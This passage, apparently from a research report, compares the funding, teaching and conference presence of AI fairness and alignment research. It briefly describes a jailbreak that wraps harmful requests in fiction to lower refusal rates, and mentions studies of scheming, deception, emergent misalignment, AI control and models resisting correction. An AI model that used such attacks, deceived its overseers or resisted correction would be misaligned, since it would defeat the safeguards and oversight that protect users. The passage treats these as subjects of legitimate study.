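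*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) examined one case in detail. Pymetrics, which sold software for screening job applicants, had paid researchers at Northeastern University to audit its product. The researchers agreed to check only a specific set of criteria. FAccT published the audit in 2021, and four of its eight authors were Pymetrics employees, including the chief executive.

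Young and colleagues argue that a company can use such a paper to certify itself, and that peer review gives the result more authority than it deserves. The concern is reasonable because a narrow audit can be accurate and still omit what matters most to applicants. But outsiders could not have examined the source code without the company's permission. We also can't judge from one paper how common the problem is. Young and colleagues wanted FAccT to require fuller disclosure, as in medical research, and to give more room to activists and people harmed by automated systems.

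Medicine has much stronger evidence on this question. Young and colleagues cite reviews that compared many drug trials by funder and found that company sponsorship was associated with results favourable to the sponsor. Individual trials could be rigorous, but companies chose what to publish and how to interpret it. Fairness researchers could similarly compare the conclusions of company-funded and independent audits. Research on sponsorship in general is still sparse. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly concern medicine and public health, and are either qualitative or limited to a few sponsors.

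NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* argues for company involvement on the grounds that companies have data, computing power and staff who know how people use AI products, and can apply results quickly. Kautz added that students on the Amazon programme might find jobs through it. NSF chose the projects without Amazon, which limited the company's control over individual grants, but Amazon had helped decide that the programme would exist.

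Some evidence suggests that industry money is good for research. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites a 2005 study in which academics with industry funding published more and said the money let them study newer and more interesting topics. But they may have published more because companies prefer to fund productive people. Barocas and Hildebrandt argue that sponsorship works as a kind of tax on the companies contributing most to the problems. They also point out that foundations often depend on industry fortunes, and that an academic conference that relies on foundations may take money from civil society groups.

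Company money probably influenced which questions researchers studied more than it changed particular findings. It made technical research that a product team could use easy to fund, while few companies had reason to pay for work on how to penalise them. Reviewers also preferred this kind of technical research, as did NSF in its calls for proposals, so it is hard to say how much difference the companies made.

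### The American government withdraws support

On April 18, 2025, NSF (2025) announced that it would no longer fund projects that benefited only groups defined by characteristics such as race or sex. It also ruled out research aimed at combating misinformation in ways that could infringe on Americans' free speech. The agency began cancelling grants the same day and refused to consider appeals.

Nextgov's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) puts the first wave of NSF terminations at about 430 grants worth $328 million. By late May, the total was over 1,700, including nearly 200 from a separate action against Harvard, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025). Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* reports that the government terminated or froze more than 3,800 NSF and National Institutes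 of Health grants in 2025, with about $3 billion still unspent.

Computer science lost relatively little in the cancellations. *NSF Summary*, by the volunteer tracking project Grant Witness, breaks down 1,043 of them by directorate. Computer science lost 85 grants and $45 million, while science education lost 417 grants and $323 million.

Between a handful and several dozen of the cancelled grants could have concerned algorithmic bias. Grant Witness has no category for the subject in that breakdown, and the 85 computer science grants could include projects on misinformation or on recruiting a wider range of students. Some research on bias may also have been counted under the social sciences.

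A keyword search of the grants would not settle the question. Grant Witness warns that "bias" has several scientific meanings. Words associated with diversity are also common in grant proposals, partly because NSF had long required applicants to explain the wider benefits of their work. *NSF cancels $1.1B in grants, most tied to DEI programs*, from the conservative news site Campus Reform, cites an Urban Institute analysis that found such words in nearly 90% of cancelled grants and about 50% of the others.

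At least one cancelled project concerned bias and AI. Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* mentions a computer scientist who was studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information. The description closely matches a University of Connecticut project that NSF and Amazon funded in 2022, although the article does not name that project. The Connecticut project also dealt with false health information, so the new misinformation policy might have been enough to end it.

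NSF's rules leave it unclear whether fairness research can be funded. A study of whether a medical device works equally well on dark skin has to compare racial groups, and NSF still allows such comparisons when they are intrinsic to the research question. A reviewer could approve the study on that basis or reject it as serving only some Americans. Cautious researchers may avoid the risk by proposing something else, and the studies they never proposed would not appear in any list of cancelled grants.

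Few dedicated fairness grants were left to cancel in April 2025. NSF and Amazon made their last fairness awards in 2022, and if those lasted up to three years, as in the first round, they were nearly over by then. NSF has since archived the programme, and the lack of a successor may matter more to the field than the cancellations.

On June 23, 2025, a federal court in California ordered NSF to restore grants that named University of California researchers as leaders and had been cancelled by form letter. NSF reinstated 114 awards at 45 institutions, but kept their original end dates unless researchers applied for more time. In April 2026 the agency suspended 18 grants at Berkeley, alleging that researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding. *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026) reports that two of the 18 were grants the court had already restored, and that the researchers say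 they had no foreign funding. The grants' topics varied widely, and Ross believes the university itself was the target. Meanwhile, new NSF grants had slowed "to a trickle".

Political pressure also affected the vocabulary of AI research. In March 2025, *Wired* reported that the government had sent new instructions to outside partners of the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tested AI systems. The instructions dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness, and asked partners to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In June, the government renamed the institute, removing "safety" from its title.

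### Why FAccT's record year says little about the cuts

FAccT received a record number of submissions in 2026, but the cuts had probably come too late to affect that number much. The deadline was January 13, 2026, less than nine months after the first cancellations. Many authors would have started their projects, or at least found the money for them, before April 2025.

The effects on people would take longer to appear. A student who joined a doctoral programme in 2022 with money from the last NSF–Amazon round could still be publishing in 2027. If a professor without a grant takes no new student in 2026, the missing papers might have come out between 2028 and 2031. Submissions could rise through the first part of that period, especially since FAccT draws authors from many countries and AI tools make papers easier to write.

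The kind of research could also change without affecting the total number of papers. Someone who loses a grant can still analyse a public dataset, but may have to give up interviews with defendants or a two-year study of a court. The number of new doctoral students, the share of papers with American authors and the amount of fieldwork would be better early signs, but ordinary counts of papers don't include them.

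### Money for alignment

Donors began funding alignment research before most of its researchers entered the field. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, awarded about $7 million to 37 projects on making AI safe and beneficial, mainly with money from Elon Musk. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

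The table lists the main recent programmes open to university researchers. Most cover AI safety in general, so the amount for alignment alone is smaller.

| Programme | Year | Amount | Main funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 2023 | $20 million | NSF, Open Philanthropy and its partner Good Ventures |
| AI safety science grants | 2025 | $10 million | Schmidt Sciences |
| Call for technical AI safety research | 2025 | $40 million | Open Philanthropy |
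| The Alignment Project | 2025–26 | £27 million | UK AI Security Institute, with companies, charities and other governments' agencies |

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. Its partners included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud computing business, Schmidt Sciences and Canada's AI safety institute. By February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had joined and total funding had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute had also chosen the first 60 projects, in eight countries.

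Companies have also run grant programmes. In late 2023 OpenAI, in partnership with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, offered $10 million for research on supervising AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved the team behind the programme the following May.

The three programmes that began in 2025 are worth about $86 million at recent exchange rates. The two large fairness programmes were worth $47 million over about five years. The comparison is rough, because charities and companies can also apply for some of the safety money, and the 2017 fund covered much more than fairness. Still, an academic who wanted to work on alignment in 2025 could probably apply for more dedicated money than a fairness researcher could in 2019.

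### Different dependencies

Fairness research had more varied funders than alignment research, but much of its dedicated public funding came from the US government. When that government changed its priorities in 2025, American fairness researchers had few large alternatives. Sponsorship of $365,000 a year could keep the conference running but would not support many laboratories.

Alignment research depends more on individual donors than fairness research does. The same few funders recur across its programmes, with Open Philanthropy supporting the NSF's and Schmidt Sciences supporting Britain's. The danger became clear in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founders had set up a charitable fund that promised grants to AI safety researchers, among many others, and some recipients never received the money. The damage would be far greater today if Moskovitz and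 Tuna decided to fund something else.

Governments now treat the two subjects differently. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for investment in making AI systems interpretable, controllable and robust, and for the federal standards agency to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk guidance. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias. Alignment researchers have benefited from this division, but their position also depends on politics. The instructions that *Wired* described had removed "AI safety" along with "AI fairness".

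Researchers in both fields take money from companies whose products they study, under similar arrangements. Amazon helped fund a programme in which NSF chose the projects, and OpenAI added to a fund that the British institute runs. Schmidt also links the two fields. Abdalla and Abdalla cite reporting that he received advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should support, years before Schmidt Sciences became a major funder of AI safety.

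Alignment researchers may find it harder than fairness researchers to work without the companies' help. A fairness researcher can test a product from outside with court records or a collection of photographs, as ProPublica and *Gender Shades* did. Some alignment questions require access to a model's internal workings or control over its training. Academics can study models whose weights are public, but only the companies can provide this kind of access to their most capable systems, and a foundation or government grant doesn't buy that access.

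## Courses and textbooks

Fairness researchers took about six years to go from their first well-known graduate seminars to a printed textbook and a place in the main guidelines for computer science degrees. Alignment has a textbook and a growing number of university courses, but student groups and non-profits still do much of the teaching. In both fields, most computer science students probably spend an hour or two on the subject at most, and there is little good evidence of what they learn.

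### From a seminar to a curriculum

A new subject often enters teaching through a graduate seminar, because a professor can build one quickly around their own research and assign papers instead of a textbook. A conference tutorial reaches many more researchers in an afternoon, some of whom then teach the subject themselves. They borrow one another's reading lists and notes, and eventually someone turns the notes into a textbook. Lecturers who do no research on the subject can then add a unit on it to a general course, such as introductory machine learning. Finally, professional societies may add the subject to their guidelines on what every graduate should know.

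These steps reach different people. A seminar might train 20 future researchers, while one lecture in a required course might reach 300 students, most of whom will go on to build software. The order of the steps can also vary. The KDD data mining conference hosted a tutorial on fairness in 2016, a year before the seminars that shaped the field's textbook.

### Two seminars and a book

Moritz Hardt, one of the inventors of equalized odds, taught a graduate seminar on fairness at Berkeley in autumn 2017, fifteen months after ProPublica's COMPAS story. The seminar was full by August 15, ten days before the first class, and had a waiting list, according to its course page (*CS 294*, 2017).

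Arvind Narayanan taught a similar seminar at Princeton that term. His *Annotated reading list for COS 597E* (2017) shares at least 14 readings with Hardt's, including the ProPublica story, two papers proving the incompatibility result and the paper that introduced equalized odds. Although ten of the 14 had appeared only in 2016 or 2017, the two teachers already largely agreed on what students should read.

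Narayanan moved the incompatibility result up to the second meeting so that the class would reach technical material early. He asked students whether four papers meant the same thing by a "positive" prediction, a point that later confused some researchers who submitted papers on COMPAS. He also asked what ethical concerns about COMPAS the fairness criteria had missed. Hardt spent about eight sessions on causal reasoning and several more on measurement and sampling. These two courses therefore can't be blamed for the early papers' narrow focus on group statistics.

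On December 4, 2017, Hardt and Solon Barocas presented much of this material at NeurIPS, then called NIPS. Their two-hour *NIPS 2017 Tutorial on Fairness in Machine Learning* approached the subject through statistics, causality and measurement.

The three teachers then wrote a textbook, *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2022). In the preface, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan say that thousands of related papers appeared during the five years they spent writing it. They put draft chapters online as they went, and lecturers in several departments were using them well before MIT Press published the book in 2023. *Algorithmic Fairness*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls it the first textbook dedicated to fairness and machine learning.

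*Fairness and Machine Learning* reduces the many statistical criteria for fairness to three, and Barocas and colleagues warn that a decision-maker could satisfy any one of them and still be blatantly unfair. The book has chapters on discrimination law, datasets and whether an institution should automate a decision at all. A chapter on algorithms for making predictions fairer, the subject of many papers from 2016 to 2018, is available only online. Students who start with this book will get a broader view of fairness than they would from those papers, although Barocas and colleagues acknowledge that large parts apply only to the United States.

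### What ordinary courses include

For *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?*, Fiesler, Garrett and Beard (2020) recorded the topics in published syllabi from 115 technology ethics courses, using a public list to which instructors had contributed. They found that "ethics" on a syllabus could mean privacy, bias, moral philosophy or professional conduct.

The same researchers looked at AI more closely in *More Than "If Time Allows"* (Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, 2020), which examined 31 AI ethics courses and 20 technical AI courses with some ethics content, all at American universities. Bias, a category that included fairness and discrimination, was the most common topic in the ethics courses, appearing in 87% of them, and COMPAS was a common example. About a quarter of the ethics courses covered the future of AI, including possible superintelligence. Instructors who share their syllabi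 are probably keener than average, but fairness had become a standard part of AI ethics courses within about three years of the first seminars.

Jeffrey Saltz and colleagues found some mention of ethics in only 12% of technical courses on AI, machine learning and data science at leading American universities. Garrett and colleagues later drew their sample of 20 technical courses from that study. Most of the 20 left ethics to the last two classes, which a lecturer who falls behind will usually drop first, and one listed it as a discussion topic "if time allows". The most common topics were bias, fairness and privacy, which the courses may have presented mainly as mathematics.

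Two more recent surveys are larger. *How AI Ethics is Taught* (Aljedaani and Parthasarathy, 2026) examined AI courses at top American universities, and *AI Ethics Education in India* (Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi, 2025) covered computing courses at India's leading engineering institutions.

| Survey | Courses examined | Courses with AI ethics | Typical coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aljedaani and Parthasarathy | 955 | 83 (8.7%) | One or two sessions |
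| Mittal and colleagues | 3,395 | 75 (2.2%) | One session |

The Indian percentage is lower partly because the survey covered all kinds of computing courses, many of which have little to do with AI. The American figure is below the 12% from 2019, but Saltz and colleagues counted any mention of ethics and looked at only 20 universities, so the difference doesn't prove a decline, though it suggests that ethics has not spread widely through AI courses since then.

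Of the 75 Indian courses, 18% covered bias and fairness and 16% covered AI safety and robustness, which mainly meant reliability and resistance to attack. Alignment came up instead under generative AI, which 11% of the courses covered, with "value misalignment" as one of several concerns in that category.

AI ethics courses don't seem to cover alignment much either. Hooper (2026), in *Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education*, recorded 285 topics in 24 AI ethics syllabi from 2023 to 2025. Only nine concerned the more distant future, such as AI with general human-level abilities, while 127 concerned present or near-future uses and their problems. Nine is not a count of alignment topics, because a class on how chatbots mislead their users could fall in the larger group. Still, students in these courses probably learn much more about bias than about supervising systems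 more capable than people.

All of these studies count courses rather than students. Syllabi also do not show exactly what was taught, since lecturers can discuss a subject without listing it or run out of time for one they listed.

### Teaching grants and curriculum guidelines

Many computer scientists feel unqualified to teach ethics, so Harvard sent philosophers into computing courses. According to Explore AI Ethics' *Embedded EthiCS*, graduate and postdoctoral fellows develop the teaching modules together in a weekly seminar, and Harvard makes the modules freely available. Another university can easily copy them but would have to find and pay its own philosophers.

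The Responsible Computer Science Challenge, backed by Mozilla, Omidyar Network, Schmidt Futures and Craig Newmark Philanthropies, gave universities money to develop such teaching. Fairness was one of many topics it supported. According to Fiesler's list of funding, the University of Colorado received a grant of $117,777 and a supplement of $53,538 for work from 2019 to 2021. This is small compared with a research grant, but enough to produce lessons that other universities can use. Mozilla Foundation's *Curriculum Library* includes a lesson from Miami Dade College on facial recognition and one from Brown on the environmental effects of computing.

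Fairness also appears in the guidelines for computer science degrees that professional societies revise about once a decade. The ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and AAAI produced the 2023 edition, which replaced one from 2013. Research universities, liberal arts colleges and community colleges worldwide use the guidelines, according to Eaton and Epstein in *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum*. The guidelines label some topics "CS Core", which ACM's *Introduction to Knowledge Model* (2024) defines as material that every computer science graduate must know. Mittal and colleagues say the new edition made AI ethics a core requirement. ACM's *AI Version Gamma* (2023), a draft of the section on AI, lists "AI ethics, fairness, trust, and explainability" among the issues students should understand, but the list does not include alignment.

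Universities don't have to follow these guidelines. Accreditation requirements have more force but are vaguer. *'Do I Have to Take This Class?'* (2025) quotes the American accreditor ABET, which requires degrees to prepare students to make informed judgments that take account of legal and ethical principles, among others. A department could meet that standard with a general computing ethics course that barely covers machine learning.

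### Alignment courses for credit

Berkeley offered a graduate seminar on the safety and control of highly capable AI in 2018, a year after Hardt's fairness seminar. Such courses seem to have become common much later. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) lists AI safety courses from 2024 and 2025 at Stanford, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon, and a student-run course at Berkeley. Princeton also offered a graduate course, AI Safety & Alignment, in spring 2025, which Zhang recommended partly for its debates about papers.

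More courses followed in 2026. UC Santa Barbara's *AI Alignment* (2026) ran in the winter, and the University of Tübingen's master's course *AI Safety* (Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping, 2026) ran in the summer. In the autumn, UMass Amherst's *Computer Science 690S* (2026) covered alignment, and the Fields Academy in Toronto offered *Mathematics for AI Safety*, with 60 places. Nobody seems to have counted all such courses, so the total could be much larger.

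Harvard's first AI safety course, Barak's *CS 2881R* (2025), has the best-documented student demand. Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, describes the course in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*. It drew 274 expressions of interest and had about 69 students. To get in, applicants had to reproduce an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. Students later recreated results from other safety papers and wrote a conference-style paper of their own. The course reimbursed groups up to about $500 per final project.

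Demand was therefore about four times the number of places. Hardt's seminar also had more applicants than places, but the size of its waiting list is unknown, so we can't say which subject attracted more interest. Both courses were at famous universities with well-known teachers, so a new course elsewhere might struggle to attract students.

Rinberg thinks the course would have worked less well for undergraduates, because the loosely specified assignments depended on students wanting to learn and not worrying much about grades. The course also took a lot of staff time. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety, replied to the post that they would consider helping with the administrative costs of similar courses elsewhere.

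Boaz Barak, who taught the course, also works at OpenAI. One reader of Rinberg's post worried that such courses might neglect the dangers of self-improving AI and focus on problems that embarrass AI companies in the short term. Another was more concerned that academics who take the dangers most seriously rarely get the chance to teach. Some students wanted more time to question the guest speakers and more encouragement to challenge contested claims in safety research.

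Courses with similar titles can cover very different material. The UMass Amherst course covers how to use people's demonstrations, preferences and feedback to learn what they want. The Toronto course includes mathematical guarantees for neural networks and the reasons an AI system might seek power or resist correction. Stanford's list of AI safety courses includes robot autonomy, feedback control and navigation, which engineers taught long before there was concern about chatbots. A count of "AI safety courses" could therefore rise because a university relabelled its robotics courses.

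Teachers of alignment courses have begun to share materials. The Toronto course recommends lecture notes from alignment and safety courses at Toronto, Cornell and Harvard. It also recommends *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a 2024 textbook by Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety. The fairness textbook grew out of university seminars, but Hendrycks's came from outside the universities and appeared before most of the alignment courses described here.

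### Reading groups and fellowships

Student groups and non-profits taught alignment before most universities did. In spring 2024, more than 20 groups around the world hosted the same two courses on alignment and AI governance, according to AI Safety Gothenburg's *AI Safety Courses*. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free 30-hour course held in small online groups. Other organisers reuse its material, as in the eight-week *Intro to AI Safety Seminar (Spring 2026)*. A student group at MIT runs *AI Safety Fundamentals* (MIT AI Alignment, 2026), an eight-week reading group with no work between meetings.

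Someone who finishes BlueDot's course has spent far more time on alignment than most machine learning students spend on fairness. Courses like this can start within weeks because no department has to approve them. But students earn no credit and have to fit the work around their degree courses. Most people who sign up are already interested in alignment, so these courses won't reach the much larger number of students who would never choose them.

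Fellowships such as MATS, a programme based in Berkeley, take people further into research by pairing newcomers with experienced alignment researchers for about three months of supervised work. This is closer to the start of a doctorate than to a course, though it doesn't lead to a degree. Fairness researchers seem to have had no training network of this size outside academia, perhaps because they could find supervisors at universities.

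### What students learn

Teachers in both areas mostly judge their courses by asking students about them. Brown, Xie and colleagues (2024) reviewed published work on ethics teaching in computing and found that 69% of the papers evaluated the teaching. Most of those relied on student surveys, course evaluations or the instructors' own reflections.

Recent studies have the same weakness. In *The AI Policy Module* (2025), students reported being more concerned about AI ethics and more confident discussing regulation after the teaching. They may well have learned something, but people can become more confident without getting better at a task. At the end of the Japanese safety course that Tan and colleagues taught, 19 students answered a survey and 16 didn't. Of those who answered, 16 said they had at least somewhat achieved the course's goals for reasoning about ethics and safety.

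The research projects are better evidence. Harvard's students had to reproduce published results, which they could hardly do without understanding the methods, and one project from the Japanese course became a workshop paper at ICLR 2025. But Harvard had chosen its students partly for their ability to do such work, so their success can't all be credited to the course. A stronger test would give a flawed dataset or a badly chosen reward to students some months after the course and to a similar group who had not taken it, then compare how many in each group noticed the problem.

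### How far each subject has come

| Step | Fairness | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate seminars | 2017 | 2018, with many more from 2024 |
| Conference tutorial | 2016 | 2023, on training models with human feedback |
| Textbook | 2023, after years of online drafts | 2024 |
| Unit in general courses | In a minority by 2019 | Little sign of it |
| Curriculum guidelines | 2023 | Not among the issues listed |

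Fairness entered the guidelines six years after the Berkeley and Princeton seminars, but most AI courses still had no ethics unit. The timing was also lucky, because interest in fairness grew rapidly midway through the decade between two editions of the guidelines, so the subject had several years to become established before the societies finished the second.

Alignment already has textbooks, and its graduate seminars are becoming regular courses. The first alignment seminar came almost as early as the first on fairness, but about six more years passed before many universities offered their own. ChatGPT was released in late 2022, when the 2023 computer science curriculum guidelines were nearly finished, which left little time to add alignment. If the professional societies that publish the guidelines keep to their usual schedule, the next edition will appear in about 2033, although any lecturer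 can add a class on alignment before then.

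## How far academic machine learning has taken up alignment

AI safety was a rare subject at the main machine learning conferences until 2023. By 2025, about one in sixteen accepted papers was on AI safety, slightly more than on AI ethics. Most of the researchers appear to work at universities. Their papers are mainly about how language models work internally, how to defeat their safeguards and how to train them to behave well. Very few are about deception or dangerous abilities.

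### A small subject until 2023

Silva and Oduro, whose language-model count supplied the ethics figures, also counted papers on AI safety, a broader category than alignment. The table compares their results with Stanford HAI's count of papers on security and safety. The approximate shares again use Silva and Oduro's totals for the same six conferences.

| | 2020 | 2021–22 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
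| AI safety papers, ten conferences (Silva and Oduro) | 34 | 126 | 160 | 580 | 1,282 |
| Share of all papers there | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| Security and safety papers, six conferences (Stanford HAI) | 168 | 500 | 276 | 521 | 641 |
| Approximate share of all papers there | 3.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% | 4.4% | 4.0% |

In Silva and Oduro's data, the number of safety papers at the ten conferences rose 38-fold from 2020 to 2025. The conferences grew 2.9-fold over the same period, and the share of their papers on safety grew 13-fold. If that share had stayed at its 2020 level, the conferences would have accepted about 99 safety papers in 2025. Their growth therefore accounts for only about 65 of the 1,248 additional safety papers, but about two-thirds of the increase in ethics papers.

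The 38-fold figure depends on a very small starting number. If the language model had missed 17 safety papers from 2020, the true increase would be 25-fold. The gain of almost six percentage points in share is more reliable, since a few misclassified papers would barely change it.

Most of the growth came after 2023. Safety papers rose 3.6-fold between 2023 and 2024, while the conferences grew by about a third. Researchers who switched to safety after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would mostly have published in late 2023 or 2024. Public alarm about advanced AI also grew in 2023, so we can't tell from the dates whether researchers were responding to the danger or to an interesting new object of study.

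The share of papers on AI safety kept rising in 2026. ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 papers, and ICML accepted roughly 6,600. About 1,000 of these papers, or 8.3%, concerned AI safety. Under the same classification, which resembles Silva and Oduro's, the share at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2025 was 6.1%. The 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, but the three conferences have had similar shares.

Safety research has also won prizes. *you should go to ml conferences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called parts of alignment and safety "completely mainstream" and said that about a third of ICML's best-paper awards were relevant to them. That estimate is one person's and defines relevance generously, but it suggests that senior reviewers took the subject seriously.

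### Why the AI Index shows slower growth

Stanford HAI's count rose only 3.8-fold between 2020 and 2025, and its share of papers barely changed. The two counts differ mainly in which early papers they include. Around 2020, many researchers studied adversarial examples, such as a few stickers on a stop sign that make an image classifier read it as a speed limit sign. A keyword search for security and safety would probably find much of this work. Silva and Oduro classify it separately as reliability research unless it concerns language models or AI agents.

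They also include interpretability, which makes up about a third of their safety papers, while Stanford HAI puts explainability under transparency. They search three language-processing conferences that Stanford HAI leaves out, which together accepted 4,200 papers in 2025.

Removing the papers on interpretability and monitoring from Silva and Oduro's count leaves about 15 in 2020 and 865 in 2025. Stanford HAI counted 168 and 641. The two counts therefore differ by a factor of eleven in 2020 but by only about a third in 2025.

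The definition matters just as much in other comparisons. Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled safety under their broader definition. Silva and Oduro's first-stage model classified only 27% of these papers as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning.

Under a broad definition, then, safety was already an established subject in 2020 and has grown roughly as fast as machine learning. Silva and Oduro's narrower count is a better measure of alignment research, because tricking an image classifier into misreading a stop sign has little to do with whether a capable system pursues its developers' aims. But their count may exaggerate how many people are new to this kind of work. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2019 and chatbots in 2024 would enter the count only in 2024, though the work was similar.

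### What the papers study

Silva and Oduro gave each of their 2,182 safety papers one main subject.

| Subject | Papers | Share | A typical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% | What happens inside a model when it produces an answer? |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 19.3% | Which inputs make a model break its rules? |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% | How can training make a model act as people intend? |
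| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 5.8% | Does a model still work when someone tampers with its input? |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% | Can a filter catch harmful requests or answers? |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% | How can people supervise a model that knows more than they do? |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | 91 | 4.2% | How often does a model give harmful or untrustworthy answers? |
| Agent foundations | 37 | 1.7% | What does mathematics imply about agents with goals? |
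| Everything else | 109 | 5.0% | |

Red-teaming papers are efficient to produce because each has a clear number to report and needs only a public model, a list of requests and some computing time. Suppose a chatbot refuses 190 of 200 harmful requests. When a researcher wraps each request in a piece of fiction, the chatbot refuses only 80, so the attack succeeds 60% of the time. A second researcher trains a filter that cuts the success rate to 15%, and a third finds a way around the filter.

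Very little of the published work concerns the dangers people most often cite as reasons to worry about advanced AI. Silva and Oduro found 14 papers on scheming and deception, in which a model hides its aims from its overseers, and 11 on dangerous-capability evaluations, such as testing whether a model could help someone break into a computer network. Two were about control, meaning ways to limit the damage from a model that may be working against its users, and one was about biological risk. Together these 28 papers make up 1.3% of the total.

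That figure is probably somewhat too low as a measure of interest. Each paper is assigned only one main subject, so a paper on training models not to deceive people could be counted under alignment training instead. These topics have also been growing. Under slightly different definitions, and with ICLR and ICML 2026 included, the same four topics account for about 100 papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, or 4% of the safety papers there, which is several times Silva and Oduro's figure but still a small share.

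Alignment is also a much smaller field than safety. There are 564 papers on alignment training, scalable oversight, agent foundations, scheming and control, and another three on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the misbehavior. All these papers make up 26% of safety papers, or 61% if all interpretability research counts as alignment. If the proportions were the same in 2025, about 1.7% to 3.9% of the papers at the ten conferences were on alignment, compared with about 2.4% on fairness.

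The range is wide because interpretability is hard to classify. Many people in the field hope to read a model's aims from its internal activity, which would let them check whether it was deceiving them. Others simply want to know how neural networks work. Silva and Oduro generally count both kinds of work as safety. They also found that 37% of all safety abstracts describe no harm. Specialists may feel no need to repeat a familiar motivation, but some of these papers could easily have been written by people with no interest in alignment.

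### From understanding models to attacking and constraining them

Interpretability and monitoring fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while the combined share of research on attacks, defences, alignment training and evaluations rose from 18% to 60%. The 2020 percentages come from only 34 papers and could easily have been different, but the number of papers on those four topics grew from about six to about 770.

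Language models are the most likely reason. Once companies released chatbots with rules about what to refuse, researchers could try to break those rules or find better ways to enforce them. Interpretability research also grew, from about 19 papers to more than 400, so its falling share does not mean people lost interest.

The number of papers on agent foundations, the most theoretical part of the subject, hardly changed between 2020 and 2025, going from six to about eight. Their share of safety papers fell from 18% to 0.6% because research on other safety topics grew.

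Theorists could also work on alignment for years without publishing at ICML. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, lists ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment. It also links to a public collection of open problems and an atlas of computer-checked proofs relevant to safety.

Safety researchers rely heavily on automated metrics, such as an attack's success rate. In Silva and Oduro's data, 94% of safety papers use them, while about 1% study people, 0.8% use evidence from deployed systems and 0.4% audit a system. Most ethics papers also use automated metrics, but ethics researchers are about ten times as likely as safety researchers to study people.

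Some safety questions, such as whether a filter blocks a known attack, can reasonably be studied without human participants. This works less well for flattery or emotional dependence, where the harm to the user develops over weeks. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17, and found broad agreement that the field needed more evidence about AI's effects on people. The researchers said they lacked time, money and access to participants. Those with technical backgrounds tended to value studies with human participants less, although several of them also criticised reducing a complicated harm to one number.

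### Research that the counts miss

Silva and Oduro read only main-track abstracts, so they missed preprints, company reports, workshop papers and journal articles. These gaps are more serious for safety than for most of machine learning, because many safety researchers work at companies, charities and government institutes where they don't need conference papers to keep their jobs.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers produce them for aircraft and nuclear plants. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists recent work on safety cases for alignment by the UK AI Security Institute, the research groups Apollo Research and Redwood Research, and AI companies. One is an argument that a model couldn't sabotage its users even if it tried, and another relies on having AI systems debate each other. None of the work listed had gone through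 formal peer review, probably because people in the field want results faster than journals and conferences provide them.

The 28 papers on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk are therefore better evidence of how much academic machine learning works on these problems than of how much work exists in total. Most of the published work has so far come from outside the field.

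Companies also keep some of their research private. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found signs that companies and universities published fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. Commercial secrecy may be one cause. If companies publish less while academics publish more, the academic share of the literature will rise even if companies are doing just as much research.

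### Alignment without a FAccT

Fairness researchers started their own conference within four years of their first workshop. Safety researchers have no comparable conference of that size. Silva and Oduro found that 97% of the safety papers they counted appeared at mainstream venues, and only 63 appeared at the three ethics conferences, FAccT, AIES and EAAMO.

Safety research published at general conferences reaches people who build models, some of whom may take it up. But reviewers there can judge a new attack by its success rate and may struggle to judge an argument about how a future system could deceive its overseers.

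As a compromise, AAAI created a separate track for its 2025 conference, announced in its *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment*, and published the accepted papers as their own issue of the proceedings. It repeated the track in 2026, when the main track received nearly 29,000 submissions. If Silva and Oduro strictly applied their rule of counting only main-track papers, they omitted the alignment track's papers, and their figure for safety research at AAAI is too low.

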